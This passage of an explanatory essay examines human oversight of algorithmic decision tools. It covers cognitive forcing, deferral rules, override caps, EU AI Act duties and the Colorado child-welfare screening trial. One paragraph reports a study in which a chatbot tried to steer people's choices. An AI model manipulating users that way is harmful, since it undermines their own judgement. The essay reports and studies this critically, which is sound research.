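Forcing clearly helped people resist wrong advice, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Forcing also did not improve overall performance. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time without forcing and 67 percent with it. Forcing therefore probably also made people reject some good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting half a minute.

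Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who did better when the AI's advice was wrong also tended to trust and like the AI less, so an agency that chooses procedures by popularity could easily choose the wrong one.

Later results are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. They followed its recommendations 71.7 percent of the time with no warning, 53.7 percent with a warning they could dismiss, and 63.0 percent when they also had to write a response to the warning. Only the warning without a written response made a statistically significant difference. The gap between the two warnings may be chance, so the result doesn't show that writing a response does harm, but it doesn't suggest that it helps either. The paper also cites a study by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) on decisions about mental health emergencies,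 a task much closer to screening than replacing the rice on a plate is. In that study, forcing failed to counteract biased AI advice.

Writing down a first judgement may also make physicians less willing to change it, which is a problem when the judgement is wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI advice chose the best treatment in only 47.1 percent of 225 decisions about deliberately complex cases.

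Recording a judgement before seeing the advice also takes time. If each one took a minute, Allegheny's staff would spend about 80 minutes a day on them. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites research suggesting that, under time pressure, showing advice before the first decision may give a better balance of accuracy and speed.

A county could instead ask for a first judgement on one report in ten, which would take about eight minutes. That wouldn't protect the other nine, but the county would learn how often the score changes people's minds. Researchers already measure reliance this way, for example in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026).

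### Telling users how cases turned out

Screeners might learn when to overrule the score if they knew what later happened to the families, but they can learn little from a single outcome. Suppose the model gives a child a 14 percent probability of removal from home, and a screener thinks 5 percent is right. If the child stays at home, the odds that the screener's estimate is right, rather than the model's, rise by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.86 ≈ 1.1. If the authorities remove the child, those odds fall by a factor of 0.14 / 0.05 = 2.8.

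In 50 similar cases, the model would predict seven removals and the screener two or three. That difference is large enough to be useful, although the county would have to wait two years for the last result. Reporting outcomes for groups of past disagreements therefore makes more sense than sending screeners news of individual families. Grouping would also draw less attention to shocking cases like those that made the weaker bail judges harsher.

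Even the grouped figures can mislead, because a family that nobody investigates is unlikely to have a child removed unless someone reports it again. Measuring outcomes by removals therefore makes decisions to screen out reports look better than they were. Hospital records would cover both investigated and uninvestigated families, but using them routinely would mean sharing children's medical data with the agency.

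Users may also draw the wrong lesson from accurate feedback. Dietvorst's participants were less willing to use a model after seeing its mistakes, even when they had seen that their own were larger. An agency should at least show users their own error rate beside the model's.

### Choosing which cases need a person

A deferral rule uses the model's prediction to decide some cases and sends the rest to a person. Removing easy reports from the queue could give screeners more time for difficult ones.

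In an invented example, p is the probability that a child is in danger. Missing a child in danger costs 4 and an unnecessary investigation costs 1. If the model screens out the report, the expected cost is 4p. If it screens in the report, the expected cost is 1 − p. A person's mistakes cost 0.3 per report on average, and the person's time costs another 0.1. The agency should pass the report to a person if

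smaller of 4p and (1 − p) > 0.3 + 0.1

| Probability of danger | Cost if model screens out | Cost if model screens in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.95 | Model screens out |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | Person decides |
| 40% | 1.60 | 0.60 | Person decides |
| 80% | 3.20 | 0.20 | Model screens in |

People would decide every case with a score between 10 and 60 percent. The range is mostly below 50 percent because missing a child at risk is worse than making an unnecessary visit.

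The example assumes that the expected harm from a person's mistakes is the same in every case. But a report that is difficult for the model may be difficult for a screener too, and then deferring it gains nothing. A screener may also be far better than the model at some reports for which the model's confidence is high. The Colorado model can't identify which low-scoring families are the subject of an urgent call, so letting it close low-scoring cases without a screener would be dangerous.

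An agency could also withhold the score in some cases. Families with no history are an obvious choice in Colorado, since the model has the least data on them.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divide the work within a single case. An AI assesses every aspect, a person assesses only a few, and the person still makes the final decision. In the simplest version of their method, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

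value = relevance² × unexplained variation

"Unexplained variation" is how much people's assessments vary in ways the AI's assessment cannot predict. "Relevance" is how strongly that unexplained part relates to the outcome. Suppose a family's history has a relevance of 3 and an unexplained variation of 0.1, while the allegation has a relevance of 2 and an unexplained variation of 1. Multiplying the square of the relevance by the unexplained variation gives 0.9 for the history and 4 for the allegation, so the screener should spend her time on the allegation.

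Tan, Sagan and colleagues tested the method on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with ten aspects such as originality and clarity. Human assessments of three aspects predicted the average reviewer score almost as well as assessments of all ten, with average errors within 0.013 points of each other. But the method chose the same three aspects for every paper, so it worked as a fixed checklist. The researchers also used a language model to extract the human assessments from finished reviews rather than collecting them separately, which probably made the predictions look more accurate than they would be in practice.

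### Mandatory thresholds

In Allegheny, a supervisor must approve any decision to screen out a high-scoring report. This rule addresses the opposite worry, that staff will ignore a warning. Such a threshold applies the same standard to every family and gives a tired screener a second chance to notice a long case history. An official recommendation can also protect staff who follow it from blame, as the Kentucky bail law suggests.

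But the approval rule does nothing to prevent unnecessary investigations, because it only makes high scores harder to dismiss. It also favors intervening when risk is high, even where intervening would not help. To avoid this, Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" based on the likely results of each available decision. They have not built one for any court, and doing so would require estimating what would have happened if judges had decided differently.

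Staff may also follow the rule in ways that don't help the family. Some Allegheny workers followed scores against their own judgement, and a supervisor can meet a requirement for written reasons with a stock phrase. An agency that reviews only overrides will encourage staff to agree with the score, since doing so avoids review. Also reviewing a random sample of cases where staff followed the recommendation would reduce that incentive.

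### A budget for overrides

Agencies could also cap the number of overrides. Pokharel and colleagues argue that scarce places, workload and managers' scrutiny already limit overrides, and they do not recommend a cap.

The main result of their model is that how readily a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides depends on how the gains from overriding are distributed, not on their size. Suppose two offices each have two decisions left and one override. In both offices, the standard rule is best in half of all cases. In the other half, an override always gains 10 in Office A, while in Office B it gains 2 nine times out of ten and 82 one time out of ten. Saving the override for the last decision is worth 5 on average in both offices, so a caseworker should use it on the first decision only if it would gain more than 5. That happens half of the time in Office A and 5 percent of the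 time in Office B. Multiplying every gain by 100 would not change either figure.

The strongest argument for an explicit override budget is that it would replace a limit workers have to guess at, as they did in Allegheny. It would also make them save overrides for the cases that matter most. If most overrides do harm, as they seemed to in the bail court, having fewer would itself be an improvement.

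However, the model assumes that the caseworker knows how much each override would gain. The weaker bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the better ones, so a cap on overrides would have restricted both. Near the end of a budget period, a worker with overrides left also has little reason to save them, while one who has run out must send an investigator even to a family she knows is safe. In child welfare, it would be safer to review workers who make many overrides than to forbid them from making more.

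### Involving users in the design

Many of these rules are meant to make people use a tool they had little part in choosing. More than two years after launch, Allegheny's developers dropped the re-referral target and added the type of allegation as a factor. Both changes addressed problems that had made screeners doubt the tool. Asking screeners about the target and the factors before launch might have revealed these problems.

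Users may want something other than a score. For *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025) held design workshops with 27 practitioners at two social service agencies in Southeast Asia. The practitioners wanted help turning notes into reports, assembling assessments from long case files and finding ideas for intervention plans. The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to build a prototype for these tasks. They had introduced the workshops with ChatGPT, which probably influenced the requests.

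Another 24 practitioners then tried the tool with anonymised case files. Several said they could copy its reports with few changes, and junior workers liked having a starting point for unfamiliar kinds of therapy. In the earlier workshops, senior staff had worried that juniors would lose the ability to think critically and would miss the tool's mistakes. The study did not measure whether the tool improved decisions.

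Staff can say whether a tool fits their work, but not whether its predictions are accurate or whether families would accept what it is designed to predict. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) treats people's views on fairness as feedback that developers could use to retrain a model. Developers would have to decide what to do when people disagree with each other or reject a factor that predicts harm well. Participation has little effect if the agency has already made these choices.

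### The person in charge under EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. For the uses listed in Annex III, they must tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them.

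None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include university admissions and some work by courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which included many medical devices in the original Act. Annex III does not name child-protection screening, so its status may depend on how authorities interpret the entry on essential public services.

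In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 human oversight policies and concluded that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. As a result, he argues, the policies give false reassurance, help agencies justify flawed algorithms and shift the blame to front-line staff. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to democratic review before adoption.

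The experiments on faulty advice largely support his view of people's abilities. Even with cognitive forcing, the best-known remedy, Buçinca's participants found the right ingredient in only 27 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong.

One answer is that overseers do more than catch ordinary prediction errors. Allegheny's workers protected some families from a software fault, probably because they could read the original records. A person with authority can also hear a parent's objection or apply a law that the model doesn't account for. The Act also requires training and support, rather than simply assuming that people are capable.

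But an agency could equip its overseers as these duties require without checking whether they catch any errors. Green's demand for evidence would make the agency check this while keeping a person in the process. The agency could put known errors into practice cases, then count how many errors its staff fix and how many correct scores they reject.

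## Whether decisions improve once a tool is in use

To learn whether a tool makes anyone better off, researchers have to compare what later happens to people whose cases were reviewed with a score and people whose cases were reviewed without one. Counting how many planted errors an agency's staff catch is not enough. Grimon and Mills made this comparison for child-welfare screening in Colorado.

### The Colorado trial

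The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. When a report about a new family came in, software randomly assigned the household to the intervention group, where screening teams could see the children's scores, or to the control group, where they could not. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The analysis covers 4,681 children. Teams did not have to use the tool, but they recorded a score in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available.

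To measure harm, Grimon and Mills obtained hospital records from the whole state and counted six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment: high-priority admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits related to drugs or other substances, intentional injuries, and visits where a doctor recorded maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after the report, because an investigation can itself lead to medical checks. They then combined the six counts into one harm index:

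harm index = average over the six counts of (child's count − control average) / standard deviation

The researchers rescaled the result so that the control group had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rare kind of visit therefore counts as much as a common one.

The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores were available to the teams (p = 0.046). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about 0.10. For comparison, the index was 0.46 higher for children whom the authorities removed from home during the trial than for the other children.

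Injury admissions fell 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). The paper's abstract gives 29 percent, probably a leftover from an earlier version. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes was statistically significant on its own at the 5 percent level. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families had apparently not just stopped seeking care. Teams chose to investigate about 30 percent of reports with or without the score.

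The randomisation went wrong in places. For several months the software overwrote some households' assignments, so the researchers left out 238 children. An attempted repair then made large groups of siblings without a listed mother more likely to end up in the intervention group, which the researchers adjusted for in their analysis. Another 80 children moved from the control group to the intervention group during the trial. Under the extreme assumption that none of those 80 had suffered any measured harm, the estimated reduction would shrink to 0.041 and the p-value would rise to 0.101. The main result is therefore close to the conventional cut-off for statistical significance.

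### Which results the researchers planned

Researchers who choose their outcomes after seeing the data can pick the ones that look best, so economists often register their plans beforehand. Before this trial began, the researchers registered it in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), the American Economic Association's register of randomised trials. Their entry listed several hospital outcomes, such as injuries and broken bones. They added a more detailed list in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the linked hospital records.

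| Outcome | Change when the score was available | p-value | Planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 | The kinds of visit, yes; the way of combining them, no |
| Injury admissions | −21% | 0.068 | Yes |
| Children in the worst 1 percent of the index | −60% | 0.004 | No |
| Children reported again | −3% | Not significant | Yes |
| Children removed from home | +8% | Not significant | Yes |

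Four other ways of combining the hospital visits gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.100. The weakest result, a 13 percent reduction, came from counting each relevant visit once, which is probably the most intuitive method. The choice of index affects the statistical significance of the effect but not its direction.

The original plan also had many other primary outcomes, including new reports and removals within periods of one month to two years, according to the AEA RCT Registry entry. With so many outcomes, one or two would probably look significant by chance. But the null result for removals is weak evidence against the tool, because removals are so rare that the trial was too small to detect even a large change in them.

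Grimon and Mills had not planned to test for the most striking result, the 60 percent fall in extreme harm, but they use it to estimate the financial return. They assume that about 20 fewer children were maltreated and that each case avoided saved the public at least $62,500, for a total of $1.25 million. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. The saving would still cover that cost if the true figure were five children, but not if the result were mostly chance.

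The racial findings depend on very few children. The agency's records listed only 170 of the 4,681 children as Black and had no race for 29 percent. Without the tool, teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with such scores. With the tool, the gap almost disappeared. But some groups contained as few as 23 Black children, so one child could change a group's investigation rate by more than four percentage points. Siblings also share a decision, so there were even fewer separate decisions than children.

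The comparison of children above and below the median was also unplanned. The planned test used the full range of scores from 1 to 20, and its result was not significant. Across Black children of all scores, the gap in investigations fell by 13 points, with a standard error of 11. Differences in harm between groups also seemed to shrink, by 55 to 82 percent depending on the group, but these changes could be chance too. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after finding a software error. The racial results justify a larger trial but are too uncertain for a county to rely on.

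### Better outcomes without more visits to high-scoring families

The fall in harm is hard to explain, because teams did not use the score to send investigators to the highest-risk families. The chance of an investigation hardly rose with the score, whether or not teams could see it. Workers also received no explanation of the scores. The researchers had planned four groups: no tool, a score, an explanation, and both. The explanation would have included factor contributions and a sandbox like Sibyl's. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the partner organisation asked them to drop the two groups with explanations because they were not feasible.

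Scores and investigations may be only weakly linked because whether the law requires or permits a visit often depends on the new allegation, which the model doesn't use. Many high-scoring families also had an open case or a recent visit. In the previous year, investigators had looked into 30 percent of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little.

Grimon and Mills think teams with the tool chose better among families with similar scores. Their main evidence is the later harm suffered by children who were screened out, or left without a visit. Because assignment was random, families in the groups with and without the tool faced the same dangers on average before the meeting. If screened-out children later suffer less harm in one group, its teams probably screened out fewer endangered children. The harm index for screened-out children was 0.06 lower with the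 tool, but this difference was only marginally significant.

Investigators' findings point the same way. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the screening team had the score, and on 6 percent when it did not. They did not normally see the score themselves, so it probably did not make them search harder. This evidence is useful because it doesn't come from the hospital records.

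Better choices reduce harm only if the visits help. Teams screened out about 70 percent of the children. If they had swapped endangered children from that group into the investigated 30 percent, the children they investigated would have faced more potential harm, by about

0.06 × 70 / 30 = 0.14 standard deviations

Yet the overall fall of 0.05 implies that the investigated children's actual harm did not rise. The visits would therefore have had to prevent at least an extra 0.14 per investigated child, almost a third of the gap between children removed from home and the rest. That is a lot to expect when only about 3 percent of investigated children entered foster care within 90 days, though it is possible, since investigators can also arrange services or warn a family, and all these estimates are imprecise. The trial did not randomise investigations, so it can't directly test whether the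 visits prevented that much harm.

### What the discussion notes show

To find out how the teams might have chosen better, Grimon and Mills studied the notes that teams typed during their meetings. They first had a program sort the notes into 131 topics and tried to predict from these whether a team had seen the score. The prediction had an AUC of about 0.55, only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that the discussions had changed only a little.

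Grimon and Mills then searched for two groups of words. Words about family structure, such as "sibling" and "custody", appeared in 59 percent of control cases and about 63 percent of cases with the tool (p = 0.059). Words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", appeared in 65 percent of control cases and about 69 percent of cases with the tool (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills interpret this as a shift of attention, in which the team could concentrate on what was happening now and on who was looking after the children because the score had already summarised the family's history.

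This account is plausible, but the word counts support it only weakly. The list of time words includes "history", "past" and "previous", which describe information the model already uses. Talking more about old reports would raise the count as much as talking more about the new one. The tool also lists a separate score for each child, which might prompt a note-taker to write "kids" or "older child" even if no one thought harder about the family.

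The tool helped mainly in complicated cases, as one would expect if it saved mental effort. The harm index was about 0.10 lower with the tool when the notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as a question mark or "unclear", and no different when they did not. The same pattern appeared for discussions of at least 15 minutes and for children with a recent hospital visit. But children in complicated cases suffered more harm to begin with, so there was more harm to prevent, however the tool worked.

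### Other explanations for the Colorado result

Some other explanations fit the data badly. The teams did not investigate more often, so extra investigations can't explain the reduction in harm. Mechanically following the scores can't explain it either, because high scores did not lead to more visits. Workers knew that researchers were studying them, but this was equally true for both groups. Grimon and Mills also checked whether teams had helped the families with scores by neglecting the control families. Control families fared no worse on days when more of the other families had scores, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

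The score might also have worked as a reminder, which is harder to exclude. Seeing any number, whether 4 or 14, might have prompted a team to think about the family's history. For 11 percent of the children in the intervention group, workers tried to see the score but couldn't because the tool was temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than the control group. This suggests that trying to see the score was not enough, but it doesn't show that the particular number mattered. A trial could test whether it did by giving some teams a plain summary of the history with no score.

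The result could also be due to chance. A p-value of 0.046 is moderate evidence for an index the researchers had not specified in advance. Chance is less likely given that all six measures fell and given the investigators' findings, although the measures overlap because one visit can count under several of them. The result is still more convincing than a fall in a single measure would be, but it needs repeating in another county.

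### What the score alone would have achieved

If the score helped the teams, the county might have done better still by following it. No group in the trial did this, because in some cases it would have broken state law. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated the result. They ranked the control children by score and supposed that the county investigated the top 30 percent, the same share as the teams did:

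| | Score would investigate | Score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Harm known | Assume no more harm than with the visit |
| **Team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit | Harm known |

For the children whom only the score would have investigated, they used

estimated harm = larger of (actual harm − R) and the lowest possible harm

where R is the assumed benefit of a visit. A child who had no hospital visits of the relevant kinds can't improve, so an investigation gains nothing for that child however large R is.

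The assumptions favour the score, because they treat cancelling any visit the score does not support as harmless to the child. Even so, the teams with the tool seemed to do better than the score alone when the benefit of a visit was below one standard deviation, though the difference was not statistically significant. For larger benefits the two were about equal, but one standard deviation is already twice the gap between children in foster care and other children. A very good algorithm might still beat the teams. When Grimon and Mills ranked children by the harm they later suffered, which nobody could know at the time, the ranking outperformed the teams if a visit prevented more than half a standard deviation of harm.

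The second estimate concerns a smaller change, a rule like Allegheny County's that makes teams investigate the highest-scoring children unless a supervisor objects. Such a rule would help only if the high-scoring children whom teams screen out go on to suffer serious harm. Screened-out children with a score of 20 had a harm index almost 0.6 above average when teams worked without the tool, and about 0.1 above average when teams had it (p = 0.070 for the difference). Teams with the tool had not investigated more children with a score of 20, but they seem to have chosen the ones at greater risk. A mandatory rule might therefore have helped a county whose workers couldn't see the score, but it would add little once they could.

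Using the score alone would also have led the county to investigate significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the unaided teams did. These estimates need fewer assumptions, since they only require knowing who would have been in the top 30 percent.

### Less favourable results in child welfare and the courts

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022) tested a similar child-welfare tool in *Does Access to an Algorithmic Decision-Making Tool Change Child Protective Service Caseworkers' Investigation Decisions?* They randomised the tool by team and day, so a family could be discussed without a score in March and with one in June. If half of the meetings have the tool, a family reported three times has a one-in-eight chance of never being discussed with a score. This design can show how a score changes a decision, but it is poorly suited to measuring what happens to children over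 many months, because families first discussed without a score may later get one.

Grimon and Mills cite the study among those in which people with algorithmic support intervened more often or took longer to decide. Neither happened in their own trial. More investigations are an improvement only if they reach children in danger. Grimon and Mills also describe before-and-after studies of the Allegheny tool, which found smaller racial disparities but less clear effects on children's welfare. The evidence that such tools make children safer therefore comes mainly from one county.

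Courts have had less success. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the introduction of risk scores for felony sentencing in Virginia. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but public safety did not improve as expected. Judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time.

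The leniency may not have been a mistake. Youth predicts reoffending, but many judges also see it as a reason for a milder sentence, so a score that uses youth only to predict risk can conflict with their aims. In Colorado, by contrast, the teams and the designers both wanted to find children at risk, even if removal was an imperfect measure of that risk.

In an earlier randomised trial in Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Lee and colleagues report that giving the judge the score had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. The trial evaluated only one judge, so it is weak evidence of how others would respond.

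In the Utah trial that Imai and colleagues describe, the same kind of score did change decisions. Their counts imply that judges released 23.6 percent of defendants without cash bail when they could see the score and 18.3 percent when they could not. Within two years, 17.1 percent of the first group and 16.3 percent of the second had a new arrest or citation for an offence that can lead to jail. This difference could easily be chance, but the true effect could also be an increase of about two percentage points.

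Whether the Utah judges' decisions improved therefore depends on what the score was meant to do. Using it didn't measurably reduce crime. But if the true effect on crime is close to zero, the judges spared some defendants the cost of bail without making the public less safe, which many people would consider a success.

### People and models together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

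The losses came mainly from tasks that required people to make a decision. Results were significantly better for tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing, although few of the experiments tested these. Combining people and AI tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Grimon and Mills cite the review's suggestion that people who have more expertise than an algorithm, and know where they have the advantage, are better at judging when to rely on it.

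Colorado's teams had the allegation and knew that the model ignored it, and managers had told them to treat the score as a supplement. The county had deliberately limited the model's information, and Grimon and Mills think this may have helped by reminding workers that their own diligence still mattered. That would be a surprising reason to leave useful data out of a model, and nobody has tested it by giving some teams a more complete model.

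More recent field studies do not overturn the average result. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University, where an algorithm helped advisers decide which students to contact. An estimated two thirds of the advisers' interventions probably relied on information the algorithm did not have. This resembles the explanation for Colorado, but the students' outcomes also depended on each adviser's style. The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues can't show whether the scores improved decisions, because officers saw a score for every applicant.

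Language models are a somewhat different kind of tool because they can respond to the details of a case in words. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, which carried out the study with the AI company OpenAI. Some clinicians had a language-model tool that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

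The study compared clinicians using the tool with clinicians working without it, but not with the language model working alone, so it doesn't show that the combination did better than either alone. The benefit to patients is also less certain than the improvement in the records, because the groups did not differ significantly in whether patients said they felt better. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover anyway, so even a real reduction in errors may change the outcome for only a few of them.
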